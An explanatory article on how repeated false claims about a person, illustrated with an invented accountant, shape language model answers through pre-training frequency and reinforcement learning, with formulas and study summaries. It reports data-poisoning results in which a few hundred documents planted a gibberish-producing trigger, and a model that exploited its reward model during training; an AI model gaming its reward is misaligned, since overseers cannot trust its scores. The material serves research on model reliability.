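# Reinforcement learning in chat language models and the effect of repeated false claims on their answers

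## Background: how a chat model is trained and where repetition enters

A chat language model is a neural network that replies in text to written messages. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People ask them about medicine, tax law and other people, and some of the answers are false. Repetition is one cause. A false claim about a person may appear many times in the model's training text, in the conversation, or in web pages the model consults before it answers. Each repetition can make the model more likely to state the claim, even when it adds no evidence. Most chat models also go through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards some answers over others. This stage can make the false answer more likely, make it less likely, or have no effect on it.

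### From tokens to answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks one of them, the program adds it to the end of the sequence, and the network computes again from the longer sequence. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of its turn. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$,

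$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a user asks whether a certain accountant has a conviction for fraud, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 as the first token and "Yes" a probability of 0.40 (the numbers are made up). If the program samples from these probabilities without adjusting them, about two in five users will read "Yes". If "Yes" is false, the rest of the answer is likely to add more false details, such as a trial and a punishment, because each token depends on the ones before it. The model generates the answer without checking a court record, unless someone has put one in the prompt.

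### The order of training

Pre-training comes first and is by far the largest stage. The network reads a huge collection of text and adjusts itself to give high probability to each token that actually comes next. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, the quantity to maximise appears as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

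where $D$ is the training text, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The formula has no term for truth. It does have something like a term for frequency: a sentence that occurs in five documents enters the average five times.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and can do little else when asked. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

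All training after pre-training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to answer prompts through the same next-token prediction, now on example answers. Preference training often follows. People, or another model in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. A newer form of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer against a known solution or runs a test on it.

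In reinforcement learning, unlike in the earlier stages, the model learns from text it has generated itself (*Controllable AI*, 2026). Researchers therefore call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. As a result, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

Training recipes vary considerably. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert lists about 10,000 example answers, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom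 the model to long documents. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the version for ordinary chat then goes through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Some developers skip preference training. Mellum 2's developers went straight from fine-tuning to training with verifiable rewards because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the training set. Questions about a private person's past seldom allow such a check, since someone would first have to establish the facts and record them as the known answer.

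Lambert's "elicitation theory" holds that post-training mostly brings out what is already in the base model, which fixes most of what the final model can do. The split of computing time used to fit this theory. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards popular, took 147,000 hours of processor time for its reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pre-training the model beneath it. But post-training has grown quickly since, and Lambert now expects the theory to hold only where post-training is light. Pre-training data still looks like the first place to search for a false claim about an obscure person, because it contains most of the text.

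### Weights and context

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network ($\theta$ in the formula above). These weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a user who tells a chat model something false changes only the context, the sequence of tokens from which the model predicts the next one.

The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Software called a chat template labels each with a role and joins them into one sequence, with markers between them. If the system first searches the web or a company's files, the text it finds is added to the sequence too. The network processes a retrieved newspaper article and a user's insistence alike as tokens, distinguished only by their labels and wording.

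Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens of context, roughly one ninety-millionth of its pre-training text. The context is normally lost when the conversation ends, unless the product saves parts of it. When a newspaper takes down a false article, a search tool stops returning it once its index is up to date, but a model that has already trained on the article keeps whatever it learned from it.

A claim can be repeated in the training text, the conversation, or the retrieved documents. In all three cases, researchers can define a repeated-exposure effect as a change in the model's answer caused by how often the claim appears, when the evidence for it stays the same.

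Developers alter how often training text repeats. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicate web pages and then added back copies of some pages, because repeating the best material improved the model. They allowed up to seven copies of the highest-rated text and discarded the lowest-rated. A small classifier trained on examples of explanations and chat rated the text, so a fluent article containing a false accusation could well score high. Removing duplicates also does not catch every repetition. For the academic papers in the collection, the filter looked for pairs of documents that were at least 75% similar. Five newspaper articles that each reword the same rumour would easily pass such a filter.

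### The case of Mara Ellison

Mara Ellison is an invented accountant with no criminal record. Somebody has nevertheless written that a court convicted her of fraud, and others have picked it up. Ten passages bear on the question whether she has a conviction:

| Passages | What they state |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ellison has a conviction for fraud (false) |
| 2 | Ellison has no such conviction |
| 3 | Nothing is on record |

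The right answer is the same whether these ten passages appear in the training text, the conversation or retrieved documents. A count of passages favours the accusation by five to two, but that count is very weak evidence until one knows where the five came from. If four of them are rewrites of the first, they add no evidence, and the tally is one report against two. An independent report would rest on its own information-gathering, such as a visit to the court archive. The three remaining passages, which found "nothing on record", are weaker evidence than a denial, but convictions normally leave records, so a competent search that finds none counts against the claim.

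If a model tells a user that Ellison is a fraudster because it trained on the five false passages, its answer is a learned falsehood. If no source states the claim, the same answer is a fabrication, perhaps produced because the training text contains many stories in which an accountant's name appears near the word "fraud". An answer copied from a page in the model's context is neither, since it has a source and was not learned in training. A reader cannot tell from the answer alone which has happened, but the remedies differ. Deleting the five passages before training would prevent the learned falsehood but might not prevent the fabrication. If a user publishes a fabricated answer and other sites copy it, the next model may learn it from them, making it a learned falsehood.

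### Repetition and belief in people

The idea that repetition alone might sway a model comes from psychology. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave people 60 plausible statements and asked them to rate how confident they were that each was true or false. Few college students would have known the answers. One false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Participants gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time and others not. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

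The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. A sentence is easier to read when a person has met it before, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is reasonable, since most of what people hear repeatedly in daily life is correct. Other sources of ease have the same effect, as this explanation predicts. For example, people rate statements as truer when the typeface is legible. Under another account, the referential theory, the effect occurs because repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. The two accounts are compatible, and most of the data fit both.

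Most studies used three repetitions or fewer, too few to show what happens with a rumour someone hears every day. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used up to 27. Their participants first saw obscure trivia statements on a screen, in random order, and rated how interesting each was. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and an equal number of new ones, mixed together, on a scale from 1 to 6. The final samples were small, with 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

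| Times shown in the first session | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic. A logarithm fit better than a straight line, but they compared only those two shapes, and the ratings flatten faster than a logarithm would. In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points and the next eight together added 0.52. On a logarithmic curve (of one plus the number of showings, as they computed it), those eight should have added more than twice as much as the first. Beyond nine showings, the differences were no longer statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the first exposure produces most of the effect, which then levels off. The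 researchers used only true statements in these experiments to avoid planting false beliefs, so applying the finding to falsehoods relies on other studies.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 of a standard deviation, a small but reliable effect that did not differ significantly between true and false statements. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. In *Repeating aids believing*, Schwarz, Jiang and colleagues describe experiments in which a single repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer even to people who overwhelmingly accepted climate science.

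The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.47 when participants only read or listened to the statement the first time, but just 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. When the first showing included some sign that the statement was false, the average effect was slightly negative, meaning that people believed the repeated statement less than a new one. Plain "false" labels did little to reduce belief in the few studies that isolated them, while telling people afterwards which statements had been false reduced it a lot. The effect of the ten Ellison passages on a human reader would therefore depend largely on whether the denials appeared with the accusation or elsewhere.

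Repetition also affects liking, which is separate from belief. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, had 72 people read nonsense words aloud, each up to 25 times. He then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. The more often they had read a word, the more positive they guessed its meaning to be, and this held for all twelve words. Ease of pronunciation could have explained this, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with invented Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, with much the same result. In another experiment, which used yearbook photographs, people liked nine of the twelve faces better when they had seen them more often.

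This mere exposure effect has limits. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that a later team looked for it with faces and did not find it. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking peaked at about 62 exposures and then fell. In the Ellison case, the two effects could oppose each other, because repetition could make the accusation more believable and the name, taken alone, more likable. However, Zajonc's hypothesis would not predict much liking here, since it covers exposure without unpleasant associations, and the name is repeated alongside a fraud charge.

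For language models, these findings are analogies to be tested, and researchers have begun to run truth-rating experiments on models. The human experiments have no stage that corresponds to reinforcement learning. Those that left days or weeks between exposure and judgment resemble training more than conversation, because participants had to rely on memory. Fluency seems to have a counterpart in the higher probability that a model gives to text it has seen often. But in people, ease of reading is a cue that feeds into a separate judgment of truth. Repetition could raise a model's probability for the sentence "Mara Ellison was convicted of fraud" without changing its answer when asked whether she was convicted, so an experiment has to measure both.

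## How repetition in training text teaches a model a false claim

### Why training rewards frequency

Pre-training raises the log-probability that the network gives to each next token in the text. Researchers usually describe this as lowering the loss, which is the negative log-probability averaged over the text. A token's loss is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05.

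Suppose the ten passages about Mara Ellison start with the same words and differ only in how they end: five with the conviction, two with a denial and three with nothing on record. If the model gives these endings the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and each ending counts as a single unit, the average loss is

$$L = -(0.5\log p_1 + 0.2\log p_2 + 0.3\log p_3).$$

It is lowest, at 1.03, when the probabilities equal the shares in the text: 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A model that gave the denial 0.9 and the other two endings 0.05 each would have a loss of 2.42, so further training would push it away from the right answer. Each passage raises the probability of its own ending a little and lowers the others, and these pushes balance only when the probabilities match the shares. The same holds for any set of frequencies $q$, because

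$$L(p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the entropy, depends only on the text. The second measures the mismatch between the model and the text, and it is zero only when $p = q$.

The log-likelihood gap (ΔLL) is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. For a model that matches the ten passages,

$$\Delta LL = \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 = \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx -0.92.$$

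The negative sign means that the false answer is more likely, here 2.5 times as likely as the denial. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two counts, so each doubling of the accusations lowers it by another 0.69, whether the new passages are independent reports or copies. If four of the five accusations were rewrites, counting only independent reports would give a gap of +0.69.

### How closely trained models follow the count

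The calculation assumes a model that can fit the text perfectly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports how small models behaved in practice after training from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

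The result depended on how the errors arose. In one set of texts, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to each type of problem. The correct solutions then received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the size of the model, and came closer to half when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In another set, the errors were random, and the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability. The smaller models did not give the correct solutions more probability than the wrong ones. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation, received less probability than the correct solution, which got 55.6% in the largest model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

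A rumour is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because its retellings agree with one another. A model may learn a rumour even more easily than a false rule in arithmetic, because it can learn the true rules from correct solutions to thousands of other problems, but it cannot work out from other people's records whether Ellison has a conviction.

Krestnikov's work also shows a problem with a common way of measuring these effects, which is to check whether the correct answer is more probable than one wrong answer. On that measure, correct solutions scored 77.6% against random errors because the model had spread its remaining probability over many different wrong solutions. Similarly, if the five accusations against Ellison each named a different crime, each would have a probability of 0.1, and the denial, at 0.2, would be more probable than any of them. ΔLL would be +0.69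 in each comparison, but half of the model's answers would still accuse her of a crime.

Results were similar for facts about people. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the pre-training of four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training text included two biographies that disagreed about either a university or an employer. With one biography supporting each version, the models completed a sentence about the disputed fact with the second version about half the time, for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. The lowest count came from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and the highest from Qwen3-4B, a newer one from Alibaba.

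### Sources, wording and other knowledge

In real training text, unlike in these experiments, some passages influence the model more than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 invented people. Five passages in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. After training, the model gave facts from newspaper-style passages a higher probability than facts from social-media-style passages in 60.7% of test statements. It favored facts from well-spelled passages over those from badly spelled ones in 59.5%. The preference for newspaper style was strong for birth dates (77.6%) and nearly absent for employers (52.5%). The experiment did not test criminal records, so it is hard to say how much a newspaper's tone would lead a model to favor the accusation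 against Ellison.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and put a newspaper's name at the start of some passages. For one set of people, most of the other passages agreed with the first group. The model then favoured that group on a second set of people, where each group had only one passage. When both groups had equal support in the first set, the model favoured neither. The researchers also reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels by giving the newspaper-style facts one supporting passage against nine for the novel-style facts.

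A model can learn something like a source's track record, but that record reflects how often the source agrees with other text rather than how accurate it is. Websites that copy from one another can therefore have a good record even when their claims are false.

Attribution should matter too, because a passage that begins "The blog alleges that" teaches the model what follows those words, and that may not fully carry over to a plain question about Ellison. The position of the attribution may also matter. When Li and colleagues moved the source's name from the beginning of the biographies to the end, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. A model reads from left to right, so it learns to predict the accusation before it sees a closing "according to an anonymous blog". However, this comparison covered only the internal representations, and the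 effect on the model's answers might have been different.

A model's knowledge of related facts can also give it evidence against a claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a readout of a model's internal activity averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, so that activity distinguished the two. After fine-tuning on one false fact, the readout for that fact fell to 0.006, about the level of a true one, but it was still 0.324 for other false facts. Training on a claim can remove the internal sign that it is false while leaving much of the model's ability to detect other falsehoods. A false claim about an unknown accountant would probably produce little such sign even before training, because the model would know few related facts.

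If four of the five accusations were word-for-word copies of the first, a filter that removed exact duplicates would leave one accusation against two denials, and ΔLL would rise from −0.92 to +0.69. Rewritten versions can pass such a filter, and models also seem to learn the fact better from them. Li and colleagues credit Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) with showing that paraphrases in the training text substantially improve a model's answers to questions about the facts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found much the same with invented biographies in an 8-billion-parameter model. At high repetition counts, a prompt containing only the person's name recovered more facts when the model had trained on varied wordings than on exact copies. Five journalists who each rewrite the same false story may therefore do more harm than five websites that publish identical copies of it.

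### Repeating falsehoods to a model that knows better

The model has no information about Ellison before it is trained on the ten passages. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied the opposite situation, in which a model has already learned the truth and is then trained on a falsehood many times. They applied continual pre-training, which developers use to update an existing model with newer text, to four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

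The researchers chose 52 facts and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal, or Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. Many of the facts came from a set of general-knowledge questions that psychologists also used to study the illusory truth effect. Each fact appeared in many passages, written in the styles of encyclopaedias, news reports, internet forums, social media and academic writing. The false version appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages.

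After training, the researchers sorted the models' answers into correct, false and ambiguous, where ambiguous answers matched neither version. They also computed ΔLL for each fact. The last two columns of the table give the measured and predicted values of this gap for the first token of the answer only. The measured values are averages over the 52 questions in the 3-billion-parameter model. The predictions assume frequency matching alone, which would give a gap of $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$ for a false share $\rho$.

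| Share of false versions | False answers, all model sizes | Measured gap, late layers | Gap predicted from frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | above 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. The abstract gives a figure of "over 55%" for shares of 50% and above, but this holds only for the two highest shares. Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% regardless of the share, so false answers mainly replaced correct ones.

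Frequency matching correctly predicts the order of the results but not their sizes. When true and false passages were equally common, the gap should have been zero, but it favoured the false claim. Even so, the models may have given more correct answers than false ones at that split, so the internal measure does not closely match the written answers. Results also varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. When every passage was false, many answers still did not match the false version, partly because prolonged training on this narrow material had damaged the models' ability to answer in the requested form.

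Models usually kept the correct answer over a long stretch of training, then switched suddenly to the false one. When all the passages were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at roughly 100,000 tokens, but at their own figure of 1,024 tokens per step, it is about a million. In human truth ratings, by contrast, the first exposure has most of the effect. Even a slow drift in ΔLL from +1 to −1 would produce an abrupt switch in the model's answer, because the more likely answer changes when ΔLL crosses zero.

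#### Where the change appears in the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A technique called the logit lens converts the network's state after any layer into scores for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. On the cheetah question, the model still favoured the correct answer through layer 24. The score then dropped sharply, and by the last layer "tiger" led by 11.5. Averaged over all the questions, the corruption occurred mostly in layers 25 to 36 whenever at least half the passages were false.

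Pham and colleagues also found that conflicts between two biographies emerged in the last few layers of all four of their models. They caution that this timing may partly be an artifact of the logit lens, which is less reliable early in the network. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the earlier layers retain the truth and the later ones lose it.

Stronger evidence comes from patching, in which researchers copy part of one network's internal state into another while the second is running. Churina and colleagues took the state at the last token of the question from a clean version of the model and inserted it into the corrupted version. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. They tried patching only on the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Because patching requires a clean copy of the model, it is more useful for locating the damage than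 for repairing it.

They add that the most strongly corrupted facts were the hardest to rescue, citing correlations of −0.58 and −0.74 between the starting gap and the improvement. But under their definitions, a negative correlation means that the improvement was largest where the model most favoured the falsehood. Those facts may still have been hard to rescue, because they needed a larger improvement to bring the gap back above zero.

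#### Which facts moved, and what else changed

Churina and colleagues report that concrete and common facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is surprising, because a common fact has far more correct text behind it. One possible reason is that a model starts out very confident about such facts, so its confidence has further to fall. But the evidence is too mixed to infer that obscure facts are safer. The cheetah question, surely one of the more familiar in the set, is among the five best-preserved in every training set-up the paper lists.

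The corrupted models could also give explanations for their false answers. Early in training, the largest one wrote that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Later in training, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetition. When the researchers asked in Russian about facts from the English passages, the models also gave fewer correct answers, though more of the answers that replaced them were ambiguous than in English.

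Standard tests could easily miss such damage. Average scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, moved by less than 0.02. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell considerably. The researchers attribute this drop to the false passages, but the control run does not support that explanation for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score fell by 0.12 to 0.16, while a control model trained on clean text for just as long lost 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, but the control run did not include that size.

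These percentages are weak evidence of how often a real model would repeat a rumour. The training text contained only the 52 facts. With four passages per step and about 12,000 steps, each fact appeared roughly 900 times, so even a false share of 0.1 meant about 90 false passages per fact. In an update to a commercial model, a handful of passages about Ellison would be mixed with billions of others. The facts in the experiment were also general knowledge that the models had already learned, and none concerned a private person's reputation.

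### How many exposures a fact needs

The *Hubble* experiments come closer to ordinary pre-training. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they inserted biographies of invented people. Each biography listed nine details, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so they could attribute differences in recall to how often a biography appeared.

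With 16 copies and 100 billion tokens of training, the larger model could fill in a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the name. A user who asks "Who is Mara Ellison?" may therefore get nothing, even if the model repeats the accusation to someone who mentions her profession, her town and her former employer. Recall also varied by type of detail, so a model may retain one fact from a page and lose another.

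A passage can affect a model after fewer repetitions than the model needs to recite it. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from Wikipedia into training data, four copies measurably raised the text's probability in the 8-billion-parameter model. A difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. A small rise in probability could be enough to change the answer to a yes-or-no question about a conviction.

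Two further results make it hard to name a single threshold. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger collection of text, which Wei and colleagues call dilution, but bigger models needed fewer copies. Commercial models are bigger and train on more text. Timing also mattered. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, which is consistent with earlier work by Chang and colleagues (2024) that Wei and colleagues cite. A rumour on many websites would normally appear throughout training, because developers shuffle their documents.

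Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, seem to contradict the finding on dilution. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every case, 250 malicious documents were enough to produce the effect they were testing, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

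Part of the difference comes from the experimental design. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with the amount of text, and a bigger model learns more from each example, which could cancel the dilution. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because they also halved and doubled the text for their two smaller models and saw similar results. The number of copies may matter more. Wei and colleagues measured how quickly recall rises from one copy upwards, and 250 copies is near the top of their range, where dilution may make less difference.

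The effect was also very different from a belief about a person. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else in the text, so no other document taught a different response to it. In Ellison's case, two denials contradict the accusation. The study gives good reason to doubt that a huge training collection automatically cancels the effect of a small number of documents. It does not show that 250 articles are needed to spread a false accusation, or that they would be enough.

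### Why people with few mentions are most exposed

If five false passages accused a famous politician of fraud and 5,000 others stated that there was no conviction, a model that matched these frequencies would have a ΔLL of $\log(5000/5)$, or about +6.9, against −0.92 for Ellison. Five false passages would be a tiny share of those about the politician but the majority of those about Ellison.

In real coverage, few articles mention that a politician has no fraud conviction, so the 5,000 denials would exist only if the accusation had already become news. Coverage of other subjects still helps, because it teaches the model many other things that commonly follow the politician's name. It also gives journalists and readers a reason to publish corrections. An accountant nobody has written about before has neither protection, and the accusation may be the only thing anyone repeats about her.

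Obscurity can protect a person from a false claim, because the model may learn nothing about them. Krestnikov cites Kandpal and colleagues (2023) among those who linked a model's accuracy on a fact to the number of documents that mention it. If that link holds here, a model given a person's name would often fail to recall a single accusation from a little-read page. The risk is probably greatest for someone who had little coverage until one false story spread widely.

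Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's answers about unfamiliar names are easier to sway. Pham and colleagues tried to switch their models from one version of a disputed fact to the other by patching a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, patching the best layer worked for 58.6% of the invented people but only 27.4% of the real-world subjects. The researchers attribute the gap partly to other text about the real subjects in the model's original training data. However, patching is an artificial intervention, and a study that repeated the same accusation about well-known and little-known people would be a much better test.

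### When a name stands beside someone else's crime

A model can also connect Ellison with fraud when every passage about her is true. Suppose she discovered a fraud at her firm, reported it and gave evidence against her manager, who was then convicted. Dozens of accurate articles would contain her name and the words "fraud" and "convicted", often within a sentence or two of each other. If someone else with the same name had a real conviction, the effect would be similar.

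Next-token training rewards any pattern that helps predict the text. One such pattern is that words about fraud and courts often follow the name Mara Ellison. A more exact pattern, which distinguishes the witness from the defendant, predicts the articles better but requires the model to track who did what. If the model has learned the loose association more firmly, a short question that names only Ellison and fraud may lead it to give her the wrong role. That answer would be a fabrication because no source states it, even though repetition in the training text helped cause it.

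The *Hubble* models provide a limited test of whether repetition can create associations that no passage states. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under random usernames into the training text. Each speaker's remarks fitted a short personal description that the log did not include. When given a username and ten descriptions, a model chose the right description about as often as it would by guessing. But when given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right username up to 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

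If accusations work in the same way, a model's answer could depend heavily on how the question is worded. A model that shows no problem when asked about Ellison might still name her when asked which local accountant went to prison for fraud. People who check a model by typing in their own names would miss this. A filter for false statements would not help either, since all the articles are correct.

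## How reinforcement learning changes the probability of each answer

Suppose a model has trained on the ten passages about Mara Ellison. When asked about her record, it accuses her with probability 0.5, denies the accusation with probability 0.2 and answers "I don't know" with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning then raises or lowers each probability according to a score. Its effect on the false accusation depends mostly on where the score comes from.

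### From human comparisons to a score

In RLHF, human raters compare answers that the fine-tuned model has generated to the same prompt. Raters disagree with one another, so developers summarise their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

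How often raters choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the difference is 0, they choose each answer 50% of the time. If it is 1, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time.

The reward model learns to predict these scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert describes. Training lowers $-\log\sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Developers normally go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen. But because it began as a language model, it may have trained on the same false passages about Ellison as the chat model. It could therefore score the accusation above the denial even if no rater compared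 the two.

The method treats disagreement among raters as noise around a stable preference. More comparisons reduce that noise, but not an error that most raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters under prolonged stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They propose a way to look for the effect but have not measured it. The same arithmetic applies to raters who lack information. A thousand raters who cannot look up Ellison's record would provide a precise estimate of which answer sounds better, which may not be the correct one.

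### The objective and its solution

The chat model now trains to produce answers with high scores. Without constraints, it could drift towards text that scores well for the wrong reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening to Beam, whose rating on held-out comparisons rose early in the first version of this training, then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model.

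The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. For each prompt, the new policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. A large β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards reward. Lambert, like most of the field, uses β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β in the notation used here.

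This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation, which sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

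$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}.$$

In words, training multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results. The constant $Z$ cancels when one compares the true answer with the false one, so the log-likelihood gap changes by a simple amount:

$$\Delta LL_{\text{after}} = \Delta LL_{\text{before}} + \beta\,(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}}).$$

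Repetition in the training text affects the first term on the right. Reinforcement learning adds the second term, which is zero whenever the two answers have the same score.

### What happens to the accusation against Ellison

Consider raters who have no means of checking her record. They like a definite answer, true or false, better than "I don't know", and the reward model learns to score definite answers 1 and abstention 0. Other raters have the court's records in front of them, and their choices lead to scores of 1 for the denial, 0 for abstention and −1 for the accusation. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

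| Answer | Starting probability | Reward, raters cannot check | Result | Reward, raters know the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a conviction (false) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.617 | −1 | 0.179 |
| She has none (true) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.247 | 1 | 0.529 |
| "I don't know" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.292 |

When the raters cannot check which answer is true, the accusation gains more probability than any other answer, although no rater preferred it to the denial. Training multiplies the probabilities of the accusation and the denial by the same factor, about 1.23, so the accusation gains more because it was already more likely. It is still 2.5 times as likely as the denial. Much stronger training would keep that ratio and only remove the remaining abstentions, until the model accused her in 71% of its answers and denied the accusation in 29%.

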